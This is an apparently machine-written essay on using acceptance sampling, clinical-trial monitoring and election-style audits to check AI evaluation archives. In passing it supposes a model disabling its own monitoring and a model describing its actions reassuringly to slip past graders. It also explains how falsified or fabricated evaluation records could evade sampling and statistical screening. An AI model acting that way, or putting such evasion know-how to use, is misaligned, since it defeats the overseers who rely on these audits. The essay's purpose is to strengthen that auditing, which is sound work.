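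Harold Dodge and Harry Romig worked out acceptance sampling for the Bell telephone system in the 1920s. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929), they aimed to protect the buyer from bad deliveries at the lowest inspection cost. The US military adopted the method in the Second World War to test bullets, which could not all be tested because firing a bullet uses it up. According to NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan*, Military Standard 105A combined tables from the Army, the Navy and Columbia University in 1950. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted a later version in 1974 as ISO 2859, with minor changes. The current text of its first part is ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026).

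The last military version, the US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), lists "data or records" among the things an inspector can check this way, and ISO's text does too.

### Working out a plan

A *lot* is a batch that the inspector accepts or rejects as a whole. A simple plan has two numbers, the sample size n and the *acceptance number* c. The inspector draws n items at random, counts the defective ones, and accepts the lot if there are c or fewer. In evaluation records, a defective item is a discrepancy.

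If a share p of a large lot is defective, the chance that a sample contains exactly k defective items is the chance of any one such arrangement, pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, times the number of ways to place k items among n. Adding up the cases from k = 0 to k = c gives the probability of acceptance:

P(accept) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k = 0, 1, …, c

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The *operating characteristic curve* plots this probability against p.

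For lots of 1,201 to 3,200 items, one of the military standard's plans has n = 125 and c = 3. If 1% of the lot is defective, the probabilities of finding zero, one, two and three defective items in the sample are 28.5%, 35.9%, 22.5% and 9.3%, so the lot passes about 96% of the time. If 5% is defective, the four probabilities are 0.2%, 1.1%, 3.5% and 7.6%, and the lot passes about 12% of the time. The military tables use the Poisson approximation for samples this large, which puts the second pass rate at 13%.

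The seller is concerned with the low-defect end of the curve and the buyer with the high-defect end. The *acceptable quality level* (AQL) is the defect rate at which the seller can expect most lots to pass, here 1%. The *producer's risk* is the chance of rejecting a lot at that level, here about 4%. The *limiting quality* is a defect rate high enough that the buyer wants a lot at that rate to have little chance of passing, and the *consumer's risk* is the chance that it passes. With a consumer's risk of 10%, this plan's limiting quality is about 5.3%.

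An inspector's tolerable rate corresponds to the limiting quality, not to the AQL. A lot with 3% defects passes this plan nearly half the time, so an "acceptable quality level" of 1% doesn't mean that accepted lots have at most 1% defects. The Department of Defense also warns that choosing an AQL doesn't give a contractor the right to supply any defective item.

### Accepting only on zero defects

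The table compares this plan with two that accept a lot only if the sample has no defects. One keeps the sample at 125 items. The other uses 41 and has about the same chance as the original plan of passing a lot with 5% defects.

| True defect rate | n = 125, c = 3 | n = 125, c = 0 | n = 41, c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | nearly 100% | 88% | 96% |
| 0.5% | 99.6% | 53% | 81% |
| 1% | 96% | 28% | 66% |
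| 2% | 76% | 8% | 44% |
| 3% | 48% | 2% | 29% |
| 5% | 12% | 0.2% | 12% |

A zero-defect rule with 125 items protects the buyer far better, but it rejects nearly three quarters of the lots that meet the 1% standard. Cutting the sample to 41 items reduces the inspector's work by two thirds, but the rule still rejects a third of those lots. Setting c at 3 keeps a few stray errors from causing a rejection, but the inspector has to read more items.

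Zero-defect plans are common where defects are dangerous. SAE International's *Statistical Product Acceptance Requirements Using Attribute or Variable Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans*, for example, lists a set of them alongside the standard tables. An inspector of evaluation records could use different rules for different errors. A missed flag on a transcript in which the model disabled its own monitoring might be enough to reject the whole lot, while a few disagreements over whether an answer deserved six points or seven might not matter. The military standard similarly separates critical, major and minor defects and lets the buyer set an AQL for each.

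The smallest sample doesn't always mean the least inspection, because a rejected lot usually means more work. *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) compares plans for lots of 1,000 items that normally had 0.45% defects. All the plans gave a lot with 3% defects a 10% chance of passing, and the inspector checked every item in a rejected lot. The plan that allowed no defects in the sample (c = 0) needed a sample of only 75 items, but it rejected so many good lots that the inspector checked 340 items per lot on average. Allowing up to two defects (c = 2) raised the sample to 170 items but lowered the average to 205.

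### A series of lots and a single lot

The military standard and its ISO successor use the results from earlier lots to decide how strictly to inspect later ones. An inspector begins with normal inspection and moves to *tightened inspection* if two out of any five consecutive lots fail. For the plan above, tightening keeps the sample at 125 and lowers c to 2, so a lot with 5% defects passes about 5% of the time instead of 12%. After five accepted lots in a row, the inspector returns to normal inspection. If a total of five lots fail under tightened inspection, sampling stops until the producer has fixed the problem.

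If ten lots in a row are accepted with few enough defects in total, and production is steady, the inspector may move to *reduced inspection*, with a sample of 50. The inspector returns to normal inspection if a lot fails or production is interrupted. The 2026 edition adds another option, skip-lot inspection, which accepts some lots without checking them. According to ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2025), the final draft of that edition, the inspector checks two lots in five, chosen at random.

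These rules make a large difference over time. Brown and Rutemiller's *An Analysis of the Long Range Operating Characteristics of the MIL-STD-105D Sampling Scheme* calculates the share of lots that would pass if the defect rate stayed constant. One case has an AQL of 0.4%, a sample of 315 and an acceptance number of 3. At a true defect rate of 1.2%, three times the AQL, about 48% of lots would pass under normal inspection alone, but only 19% would pass under the full set of rules. Some of the difference comes from the paper's assumption that when sampling stops, the inspector rejects the next ten lots and checks them in full.

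This protection depends on a long series of similar lots. ISO notes that the AQL is meaningful only with rules for switching and stopping, because a single plan can easily accept a lot that is at or somewhat above the AQL. An evaluation that a developer runs every night with the same tasks and grader might qualify as such a series. A major model release probably doesn't, because releases are infrequent and the developer often changes the tasks, grader and model together.

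For a single lot, the inspector should choose the limiting quality first. Part 2 of ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020) covers this case. The zero-finding sample is a plan of this kind with c = 0, where c is the number of discrepancies allowed. For a tolerable rate of 1%, allowing one discrepancy raises the sample from 299 records to 473, and allowing three raises it to 773. The extra reading makes a sound archive much less likely to fail. An archive with a true rate of 0.2% passes the 773-record test about 93% of the time, compared with 55% for the zero-finding sample. The inspector must choose the plan before looking at any records, because raising c after finding a discrepancy would increase the risk of passing a bad archive.

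The military tables also prescribe larger samples for larger lots. Under the usual settings, a lot of 3,000 needs a sample of 125 and a lot of 100,000 needs 500. A larger sample separates good lots from bad ones more sharply, which matters more for a large lot because a wrong decision about it has greater consequences. The probability formula itself doesn't require the increase. The tables are unsuitable for defect rates measured in parts per million, so they wouldn't help test a claim that a model misbehaves once in a million attempts.

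### Checking rejected lots in full

A factory doesn't have to throw away a rejected lot. In *rectifying inspection*, someone checks every remaining item and corrects or replaces the defective ones. This is impossible for bullets, which have to be fired to be tested, but it works well for transcripts because reading one doesn't destroy it.

The buyer then receives a mixture of accepted lots, which still contain most of their defects, and corrected lots, which should contain none. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* gives the average defect rate after inspection as

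AOQ = P(accept) × p × (N − n) / N

where N is the lot size and AOQ stands for average outgoing quality. For evaluation runs of 3,000 transcripts and the plan with n = 125 and c = 3, the results are:

| Wrong scores before inspection | Wrong scores after inspection | Average transcripts read per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 233 |
| 2% | 1.5% | 819 |
| 5% | 0.6% | 2,644 |

The error rate after inspection is highest, at about 1.5%, when about 2.3% of scores are wrong to begin with. Worse runs end up with a lower error rate because they nearly always fail and get a full check. The 1.5% maximum is called the *average outgoing quality limit*. It is an average over many runs, so a particular run that passes can have a much higher error rate.

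Rectifying inspection also gives the producer a reason to do better work. At ten minutes a transcript, checking a rejected run of 3,000 takes about 500 hours. If the developer has to pay for that, fixing a faulty grader beforehand will usually be cheaper. Dodge and Romig reported this effect at Bell, where factories controlled quality during production to avoid a full check.

### Choosing the lot

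These calculations all depend on what the inspector treats as a lot. Dodge and Romig wanted a lot to contain items from a common source, made under essentially the same conditions, and warned against combining batches that were likely to differ in quality. In AI evaluations, a lot could be a single run, all the runs of one benchmark, or all the runs behind a model release.

Combining runs into one lot can hide a bad run. Suppose a release rests on 20 runs of 3,000 transcripts each. Nineteen have no scoring errors, but the twentieth, which tests whether the model helps with cyberattacks, has 10% of its scores wrong. If the inspector treats all 60,000 transcripts as one lot and draws 125, only about six will come from the bad run. The overall discrepancy rate is 0.5%, so the lot passes 99.6% of the time. If the inspector instead draws 125 transcripts from the bad run alone, that run passes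 about 0.1% of the time.

A much larger sample from the combined lot wouldn't solve this, because the true overall rate is only 0.5%. The test would correctly show that the average is acceptable, but customers worried about cyberattacks need to know about the one run. Taking a few transcripts from every run doesn't help either if the inspector combines the results to make a single decision.

Testing each run separately means reading 2,500 transcripts instead of 125, which takes about 417 hours instead of 21. It also produces more false alarms. If all 20 runs had a discrepancy rate of exactly 1%, there would be a 53% chance that at least one would fail. At 0.5%, the chance would be about 7%. An inspector who doesn't have time for 20 separate tests could test the runs behind the most serious claims one by one and combine the rest.

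The best lot is usually a single run on one version of the model, with one set of instructions for the grader. If an engineer restarts the run halfway through with a different prompt, the inspector should treat the two halves as separate lots. Combining every model's results on one benchmark is less suitable because a grader's accuracy may differ between models. The inspector should set the lot boundaries before seeing any scores, or the developer could hide a bad run by grouping it with enough good ones.

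### Deming's objection

W. Edwards Deming, a statistician known for his work on manufacturing quality, argued that sampling a batch is often a waste of money. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) describes his all-or-none rule, under which the cheapest policy in certain conditions is to inspect either every item or none.

The rule compares the cost of reading a transcript with the cost of leaving a wrong score in the archive. Suppose these are $20 and $1,000. If 1% of scores are wrong, each unread transcript costs an average of $10 in errors, so reading none is cheaper. If 5% are wrong, the average is $50, so reading them all is cheaper. The two policies cost the same when the error rate is 20/1,000, or 2%. Sampling doesn't help if every transcript independently has the same known chance of being wrong, because errors in the sample then give no information about the unread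 transcripts.

But an inspector rarely knows the error rate, and it may vary widely between runs. Suppose a developer submits ten runs of 3,000 transcripts. Nine have 0.5% wrong scores and one has 10%, but the inspector doesn't know which. The average rate is 1.45%, below the 2% threshold, so an inspector applying Deming's rule to the average would read nothing and miss 435 errors, which would cost $435,000. Reading everything would cost $600,000. If the inspector instead samples 125 transcripts from each run, with an acceptance number of 3, and fully checks any run that fails, the expected cost is about $214,000, because the inspector will almost always find the bad run.

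Deming's argument is sound when the process is stable and its error rate is known, as the rule assumes. An outside inspector usually samples because nobody has shown that those conditions hold. The rule does support examining every one of the most serious records, as auditors do with large items.

### When the producer chooses where the defects go

Factory inspectors mostly worry about worn tools and careless work. But a developer who wants to mislead an inspector can choose which records to falsify, and some of the usual assumptions of acceptance sampling then fail.

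Brown and Rutemiller describe the traditional assumption that each item has the same fixed chance of being defective. This assumption is the first to fail here, because a dishonest developer could leave 19 runs untouched and falsify the twentieth. The past results would then be no guide to the next one.

That also makes reduced inspection dangerous. A developer could submit ten honest runs, qualify for the smaller sample, and then submit a bad run when it matters most. Under the military standard's reduced plan, a run with 5% discrepancies would pass about 76% of the time, compared with 12% under normal inspection. Skip-lot inspection would be worse, because the inspector might not open the run at all. An inspector who suspects deliberate falsification shouldn't reduce inspection just because earlier runs passed.

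Dodge and Romig also assumed that inspectors never overlook a defect, which was already optimistic for factory parts and fails against a careful forgery.

The basic sampling formula still holds if the inspector draws the sample. Suppose a lot of 3,000 transcripts contains 150 discrepancies. A random draw gives every possible set of 125 transcripts the same chance of selection, so it doesn't matter whether the discrepancies are spread evenly, bunched together or hidden in the dullest tasks. SAS's *Types of Sampling Plans* calls this Type A sampling, in which the probabilities depend on the number of defective items in one finite lot. The calculation needs no assumption about how the defects got there, provided nobody changes the lot after the draw.

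The average outgoing quality limit also holds whatever the developer does to a particular run, as long as the inspector recognises the discrepancies and fully checks every rejected run. With runs of 3,000 records, the expected discrepancy rate after inspection is at most about 1.5% for each run, so the average over many runs can't exceed that either. But the limit counts all discrepancies equally, so a developer could stay within it and still put every false score in the few tasks that matter most. This is a good reason to make those tasks a separate lot.

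Drawing a new sample after a run fails weakens a sound plan, just as doubling a failed sample does in auditing. A run with 5% discrepancies has about a 48% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The inspector should therefore treat the first failure as final unless someone independent of the developer reads the whole run and corrects it.

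## Clinical trial monitoring: partial checks of source records and statistical screening

Factory inspectors usually judge one lot at a time. Clinical trial organisers can also compare hospitals with each other, because dozens of hospitals collect the same data under the same instructions, and a hospital with bad data may look different from the others. They check some of the data against patients' medical files, and they run statistical tests on all of it to decide which hospitals need a closer look.

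### Checking the forms against the files

In a clinical trial, staff at each participating hospital or clinic, called a *site*, copy results from medical files into the trial's forms. The sponsor, such as a drug company or university, then analyses the forms. *Source data verification* means comparing the forms with the original files. *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research* (Hamidi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice back to 1746 and cites estimates that it takes up 46% of the time that sponsors' monitors spend at sites and accounts for 25% to 40% of a trial's costs.

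Much of that cost came from checking every figure for every patient. After investigators discovered fraud in a large American cancer research group, the US National Institutes of Health tightened its monitoring requirements, and many sponsors began treating a complete check as proof of sound data. Hamidi and colleagues disagree, because a person comparing two documents by eye overlooks things. Hatayama and Yasui (2020), in *Bayesian central statistical monitoring using finite mixture models in multicenter clinical trials*, add that a monitor who reads everything at one site still cannot compare that site with the others.

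Regulators have since moved to *risk-based monitoring*, in which the sponsor concentrates on the data and sites where errors would do most harm. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended it in 2013. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common rules for drug regulators, added it to its guideline on good clinical practice in 2016. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) applies the latest revision. *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (EMA, 2026) calls for a "risk-based and proportionate approach" and for effort to go to the activities that matter most to a trial's objectives. Its principles and first annex took effect in the European Union in July 2025, and a second annex, which covers remote data collection among other things, follows in January 2027. The FDA released its final version in September 2025, according to *ICH E6(R3) Unpacked* (Galio,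 2026).

In AI evaluation, the score table corresponds to the trial's forms and the transcript to the medical file. *ICH E6R2 to ICH E6R3 Comparison* (2025), from the Association of Clinical Research Professionals, notes that the new guideline counts relevant metadata as part of a source record. For a transcript, that would include the time of the attempt, the exact version of the model and the version of the grading instructions. Without these details, an inspector can check whether the score fits the transcript's text, but not whether the transcript belongs to the run that the developer reported.

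### Does checking less do any harm?

The best direct test of partial checking is ADAMON, a German study that randomly assigned 213 sites from 11 academic trials to two kinds of monitoring (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017, *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*). At 104 sites, monitors verified all the data for every patient. At the other 109, they confirmed that every patient existed and had consented, but checked other key data for only some patients.

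The size of that sample depended on the site. In trials of intermediate risk, monitors checked the key data of at least 20% of patients at a site with no noticeable problems and at least 50% at a site with some. They also verified everything for one patient in the site's random sample, to catch systematic errors. In low-risk trials, they normally visited each site once and checked 20%. These rules resemble a factory inspector's switch between normal and tightened inspection, except that a monitor's judgement of the site could trigger the switch.

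Independent auditors then reviewed the files of 1,618 patients at 156 of the sites, without knowing how each site had been monitored. They looked for major violations in five areas, such as consent, eligibility and the reporting of serious adverse events, and found at least one in 996 patients (62%). The rate was 64% under full checking and 59% under partial checking, which used less than half the resources. After allowing for differences between trials and sites, Brosteanu and colleagues estimated that the odds of a major violation in a patient's file were 0.96 times as high under partial checking as under full checking, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.67 to 1.39.

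ADAMON was a *non-inferiority* study, so the researchers chose in advance how much worse the cheaper method could be and tested whether it stayed within that margin. They allowed the odds of a violation to be up to 1.82 times as high, or 0.60 higher on the logarithmic scale. They had expected violations in about 7% of patients, and the margin would have allowed a rise from that rate to 12%. Violations turned out to be more common, which made the margin generous. From a starting rate of 50%, it would have allowed a rise to 65%. However, the result was much tighter than the margin, because full checking could have reduced the violation rate by at most 8.2 percentage points.

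This shows that full checking added little benefit. It doesn't show that either method worked well, because every group of sites was monitored, and partial and full checking would also have had equal results if monitoring had no effect on violations. Monitors did get some problems corrected, especially in consent forms, but later patients at a site had no fewer violations than earlier ones, and Brosteanu and colleagues saw no sign that either method prevented violations. They attributed part of the high violation rate to needlessly complicated trial rules. They also left out high-risk trials, where the two kinds of monitoring would have differed little.

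Among the ADAMON patients checked in all areas, monitors found problems in 62% under full checking (456 of 735) and 64% under partial checking (196 of 306). Checking some patients therefore gave about the same estimate of how common problems were as checking all of them.

Auditors also counted 290 serious adverse events that sites had reported late or not at all. Of those under partial checking, 31% were still unreported at the audit, compared with 18% of those under full checking. This is probably the study's most important finding for an inspector worried about missing results, but the comparison was not the study's main purpose and does not adjust for differences between sites. Still, it is plausible that a monitor who opens fewer patient files will miss more events that nobody wrote on a form.

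### Six million dollars of rechecking

A natural experiment during the pandemic showed the cost of source data verification. The I-SPY COVID trial tested 11 treatments in 1,111 severely ill patients at 30 main American sites. Monitors could not travel, so the organisers relied on a short daily checklist, automatic transfer of some laboratory results, and central review. After the treatment arms had closed, a federal funder asked for extensive checks against the medical files. *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* (Abbasi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

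Monitors rechecked 340,532 data fields from 333 patients, which led to changes in 1,234 of them (0.36%). The work took about 61,000 hours and cost $6.1 million, or $18 per field and nearly $5,000 per change. The recorded day of recovery changed for nine patients, by a median of two days, but no patient's record changed as to whether they had recovered or died. Monitors also found two adverse events that the trial had not recorded anywhere, but no conclusion about any treatment changed.

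Much of the gap between 0.36% and ADAMON's 62% comes from the unit of counting. Abbasi and colleagues counted fields, about 1,000 for each patient they checked, so 0.36% is nearly four changes per patient. ADAMON counted patients with at least one major violation, which could be a missing signature or a late report as well as a wrong number. An AI developer could also make an error rate look tiny by counting every message or tool call in a transcript as a separate item. An inspector should count the unit that enters the published figure, usually one score per transcript. In I-SPY COVID, the closest equivalent is the nine changed recovery dates among 333 patients, or 2.7%.

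Sites and monitors chose which patients to recheck, without formal guidance, so nobody can calculate how far the rate among the other 778 patients might differ from 0.36%. The 0.36% may also overstate what the checks achieved, because it includes every change made during the seven months of rechecking, and some of those changes had other causes.

Abbasi and colleagues conclude that careful data collection could make manual verification unnecessary. Their argument is good for trials like theirs, which was designed to detect large benefits. Ten of the 11 treatments had already failed to show one, and a few shifted recovery dates were unlikely to change that. Errors can affect a claim about rare events far more. The assumed flag rate in the Codex example is only 0.37%. If 0.36% of the scores in that archive were wrong, and all the errors were missed flags, the true rate would be nearly double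 the published one.

Errors distort comparisons less than they distort absolute rates. The same staff enter data for both arms of a randomised trial, so careless mistakes tend to blur the difference between the arms without favouring either. Similarly, if OpenAI's grading had missed half of all misbehaviour by both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, the finding that Astra received half as many flags would still hold, but each model's measured rate would be half its true rate. The comparison would be misleading if the grader missed a larger share of one model's misbehaviour than the other's, for instance because the newer model described its actions more reassuringly.

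### How much does a checker miss?

All of these studies rely on people to find errors, so the results depend on how many errors people notice. *Sensitivity* is the share of true discrepancies that a checker recognises. To find measures of it, Hamidi and colleagues screened 755 records and included 28 articles, 16 of which reported numbers. None gave an absolute measure of how accurate source data verification is. The studies compared one way of checking with another, or counted how many findings led to a change in the database. One treated a complete check as the gold standard, though it reported that errors remained afterwards.

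Hamidi and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion to Abbasi and colleagues. They argue that a sponsor who cuts back on checking without knowing how sensitive the checking is doesn't know what risk it is taking. They also offer an unflattering explanation for results like ADAMON's: if checking is unreliable, doing less of it will not make the data noticeably worse. The existing studies can't settle the disagreement. But even if I-SPY COVID's monitors had caught only half of the errors, the true error rate would have been about 0.7% of fields, which is still small.

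ADAMON does allow a rough estimate for one kind of record. Monitors and auditors both examined the consent process for 1,402 patients. The monitors reported a problem in 432 cases, and the auditors found one in another 76 that the monitors had passed. The monitors therefore caught 85% of the 508 known cases. This probably overstates the share they caught, because it leaves out any problem that both teams missed. Checking a consent form for a signature and a date is also much easier than deciding whether a long agent transcript contains a breach of permissions.

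If a reader recognises only a share s of discrepancies, the effective discrepancy rate in the sampling formula falls from p to s × p. When s is 85%, the sample needed to support a tolerable rate of 1% with zero findings grows from 299 records to 351. An inspector can measure s by mixing in transcripts with known problems without telling the readers, which trial monitors can hardly do with a hospital's medical files.

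### Visiting the sites that look worst

A sponsor can send monitors only to sites that show warning signs. Stenning, Cragg and colleagues (2018) tested this approach in the TEMPER study, reported in *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*. Three large British cancer trials already used "triggers", such as a site returning fewer than 80% of its forms or treating patients whose test results were out of range. The researchers paired each of 42 sites that had set off triggers with a site of similar size and age that had set off few or none, and had monitors visit both.

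Monitors found at least one new major or critical problem at 88% of the triggered sites and 81% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Many of these problems were delays in asking patients to consent again after safety information was updated. When these were excluded, as an independent committee had recommended before the first analysis, the rates were 86% at triggered sites and 60% at the others. The triggers had some value, but a sponsor who relied on them would have skipped many sites with serious problems. High recruitment, a common reason for a visit, did not predict problems.

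In *Assessing the potential for prevention or earlier detection of on-site monitoring findings*, Cragg, Hurley and colleagues (2020) reviewed the 312 major and critical findings from TEMPER. They judged that trial organisers could in theory have prevented or detected 306 of them centrally, without a site visit, for example by keeping a log of when each patient had consented again. They call this a best case. It would require many separate procedures, and only 19% of the trial staff invited to rate the proposals' feasibility responded.

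The lesson for evaluation archives is to let a program handle whatever it can check in full. It can confirm that each of the ten million transcripts has a score, a model version and a plausible time stamp, leaving the random sample for questions that require reading. But the TEMPER visits also uncovered 25 adverse events and 12 trial outcomes that sites had never reported. Cragg and colleagues suggested searching national hospital databases for unreported events, but the people they consulted were unsure that it could be done.

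### Comparing every site with the rest

Triggers depend on someone guessing in advance what a bad site looks like. *Central statistical monitoring* makes fewer assumptions. A computer runs many standard tests on all the trial's data and compares each site with the others. *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management* (Fronc, Jakubczyk and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual kinds of test. Some compare averages or the proportion of patients with a given symptom. Others compare how much measurements vary, because people who invent blood pressures tend to make them too similar. Others check for overused final digits, missing data, and the normal links between measurements, such as height and weight.

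Each test produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the site were like the rest. Honest sites differ too, since one hospital treats older patients than another, so the software uses statistical models that allow for a normal amount of variation between sites. It then combines the p-values into one number for each site. Fronc and colleagues give a simplified formula for site i:

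combined valueᵢ = exp( Σ wⱼ ln pᵢⱼ / Σ wⱼ )

Here pᵢⱼ is the site's p-value on test j, and wⱼ is that test's weight. This is a weighted geometric mean. If a site had p-values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.001 on three equally weighted tests, the combined value would be the cube root of 0.00005, or 0.037. Tests that largely repeat one another get less weight, so that one oddity doesn't count many times.

The combined value can't be read as a p-value, because with many independent tests of ordinary data it settles near 0.37, and a site at 0.30 may already be very unusual. The software therefore uses resampling to estimate how often a value as low as the site's would arise by chance, which gives an overall p-value, P. The *data inconsistency score* is −log₁₀ P, so a score of 1.3 corresponds to a P of 0.05 and a score of 4 to a P of 0.0001.

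### The fraudulent centre in ESPS2

The Second European Stroke Prevention Study (ESPS2) randomised 7,040 patients at 60 centres between 1989 and 1995 to test two drugs against stroke. One centre enrolled 438 of them. Most were real patients with the right disease, but the investigator never gave them the trial drugs. The trial's leaders noticed inconsistencies in the forms, blood samples eventually exposed the fraud, and a court convicted the investigator.

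de Viron, Trotta and colleagues (2021), in *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring*, gave the old database to an analyst who did not know which centre was fraudulent, what it had done or how much of the data was affected. The software ran 838 tests on each centre, including 337 for missing data or unusual numbers of records. The fraudulent centre came second of the 60, with a score of 4.14. Its patients' pulse rates and laboratory results varied too little, and it had reported no minor side effects at all.

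The researchers then repeated the analysis on successively earlier versions of the database. The centre fell just short of the threshold when it had produced 20% of its data and first crossed it at 25%, in May 1991, when it had enrolled 205 patients. The trial team began its own detailed statistical assessment of the centre 13 months later, in June 1992, and confirmed the fraud a year after that.

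This result is impressive, but the centre was one of five that scored above 1.3. The highest-scoring centre was innocent and stood out only because its patients were older and sicker. Three more scored between 1.4 and 1.6, which may have been chance, since a 5% threshold would flag about three of 60 honest centres. The analysis also used a cleaned database, which may have made the pattern easier to see than during the trial. Several authors worked for CluePoints, which sells the software.

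An inspector can therefore use a high score to decide where to look, but not to determine what is wrong. In ESPS2, blood samples proved the fraud because they were incompatible with the doses that patients were supposed to have received. The fraud did not distort the trial's main results, because the centre had only 6% of the patients and treated all of its groups equally badly.

### Does the screening work in general?

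In *Does Central Statistical Monitoring Improve Data Quality?*, de Viron, Trotta and colleagues (2024) examined 1,111 sites in 159 trials that had used the CluePoints software. All the sites had scored above 1.3, and the trial teams had investigated them. By the time the teams closed their investigations, scores had fallen at 83% of the sites. In two older trials that had not used central statistical monitoring, scores fell at only 56% of the high-scoring sites.

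Some improvement would happen without any intervention, because extreme site scores are often partly due to chance and tend to move back towards normal, an effect known as regression to the mean. The 56% is meant to measure this effect, but it is based on only 43 sites and has a 95% confidence interval from 41% to 70%. One of the two trials, a neurology trial with 60 sites and 7,000 patients, looks very much like ESPS2 itself. If so, a trial from the early 1990s is being compared with trials that ran after 2015.

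The final score was also measured at different points in the two groups. In the trials with screening, it was the score on the day the team closed its last query at the site, and teams are presumably more inclined to close queries when the numbers look better. In the comparison trials, it was the score at the end of the trial. De Viron and colleagues urge caution because trials were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Four of the five authors were CluePoints employees, and three held stock in the company.

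Even a perfect comparison would leave out the sites that the software never flagged. The best source on those sites is *Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring* (Cragg, Hurley and colleagues, 2021), which reviews 30 reports on ways to spot problem sites from central data. Sensitivity, the share of problem sites that a method catches, was available for only a few of them and ranged from 33% to 100%. Both extremes are based on very few sites. One method caught one of three sites with fabricated data, and another caught the only site with serious findings. Several other methods had sensitivities between 83% and 89%, including one that identified 13 of 15 sites where regulators had found problems. But regulators had inspected only 21 of the 413 sites in that study, so it is unknown how many problem sites the method missed among the rest.

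The review gives a sensitivity of 52% for TEMPER, but random selection would have scored 50%, because half of the paired sites had set off triggers by design. If a sponsor visited only the most suspicious tenth of its sites, and TEMPER's rates held, it would reach about 11% of the sites with serious problems. Cragg and colleagues concluded that no method had yet proved reliable enough to justify wider use in deciding which sites to monitor. An inspector who reads records because screening flagged them should therefore do so in addition to the random sample and keep the two sets of results separate, because discrepancies from suspicious runs would inflate an estimate for the whole archive.

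### Screening AI evaluation records

Central statistical monitoring works in trials because every site does the same job, whereas evaluation runs often involve different tasks. A run that tests hacking skills and a run that tests medical advice will differ in length, tools and failure rate even if both are recorded honestly. A computer could score each run, but most of the high scores would reflect differences between the tasks. de Viron and colleagues recommend at least five sites for the method, and an inspector would likewise need at least five runs of the same tasks under the same settings.

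A more serious problem arises when many runs share the same fault. In simulations that de Viron and colleagues cite, the method could miss atypical data when more than 20% of a trial was affected, for example because many centres had misunderstood the same instruction. Suppose, for example, that a developer runs 1,000 attacks on a model 20 times, and about 50 attacks succeed each time. In some runs, somebody relabels 30 of the successes as failures, leaving about 20 recorded successes.

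| Falsified runs | Average successes per run | How far a falsified run lies below the average | The same gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 48.5 | 28.5 | 3.0 |
| 4 of 20 | 44 | 24 | 1.8 |
| 10 of 20 | 35 | 15 | 0.9 |
| 20 of 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The standard deviation measures the spread among all 20 runs. Falsifying more runs pulls the average down and widens the spread, so each false run stands out less. With four false runs, each one is within the usual warning limit of two standard deviations. If all 20 are false, their results are identical and none stands out.

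The last row is the most likely case, even if nobody is dishonest. A developer often uses one set of grading instructions, one grading model and one data pipeline for everything, so a single line of code can put the same error into every transcript. If the instructions are too lenient, every run will be graded too leniently by a similar amount. Hospitals can also share an error, for example when they all misread the same instruction, but each has its own staff and makes many of its mistakes independently.

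Some comparisons are still possible, such as between graders. Suppose 20 people each mark a random 2,700 of the 54,000 Codex transcripts and raise 200 flags in total. Each should raise about ten. A typical grader would raise two or fewer only 0.3% of the time, so anyone who does deserves a closer look. The test is weak, however, because a grader who overlooks half of the bad transcripts would fall that low only 12% of the time. Severity scores from 0 to 10 would help, since de Viron and colleagues found continuous measurements more informative than yes-or-no ones. Having two graders mark the same transcripts would also help, as long as they are independent. Two copies of one *scanner*, a language model prompted to flag a defined kind of problem, are likely to make the same mistakes.

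An inspector can also compare the dates of changes in the flag rate with the dates of changes to the grading process. If flags become half as common on the day a developer rewrites the grading instructions, and the model has not changed, the new instructions are probably the cause. Regrading a few hundred older transcripts under the new instructions would test this.

Comparing model versions is harder because developers intend new versions to behave differently, so a fall in bad behaviour may be real. Tests for missing data are more useful here. If 1% of the old model's attempts crashed and 4% of the new model's did, the extra 3% of 54,000 attempts would be 1,620, eight times the number of flags in the example. The inspector would want to know what happened in those attempts before accepting that the new model is safer.

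All of these comparisons use the developer's own records, so they cannot reveal a fault that all the records share. Comparing the records with an outside evaluator's results can. If a developer reports 20 successful attacks in 1,000 and an independent laboratory gets 50 in 1,000 on the same model and tasks, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 1,000 times. The laboratory must use the same safeguards and the same number of attempts per task, or the developer can fairly attribute the gap to those differences. It must also grade the results independently, because using the developer's grading instructions would reproduce any leniency in them.

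Deliberate fabrication may be harder to detect in AI records than in medical ones. The fraud at the ESPS2 centre was detectable because people are bad at inventing realistic variation. An AI developer could copy genuine transcripts from a harmless run or have a language model write new ones, and either kind could have the normal spread of lengths, times and scores. Statistical screening would then find nothing unusual, and the inspector would need separate records, such as server logs, to expose the forgery.

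## Election audits: testing a reported outcome against the ballots

Statistical screening compares an organisation's records with one another, so it can miss a fault they all share. Election officials can check their machines against the paper ballots that voters marked, which the machines didn't produce.

In a *risk-limiting audit*, officials draw ballots at random and people read them until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough. If it never is, they count every ballot by hand, and that count replaces the reported result. No American state required such audits when Lindeman and Stark (2012) explained the method in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*. Sixteen states now use them, according to Texas officials cited in *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (Radcliffe, 2026).

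The audit tests whether the reported winner won, but not the exact tally, which can be off by thousands of votes without changing the winner (Stark, 2022).

### The risk limit

If the reported outcome is wrong, a full hand count would correct it. The *risk limit* is the largest chance that the audit will stop before reaching that count. The limit applies whatever caused the wrong outcome, including software bugs and fraud, provided the paper ballots are sound.

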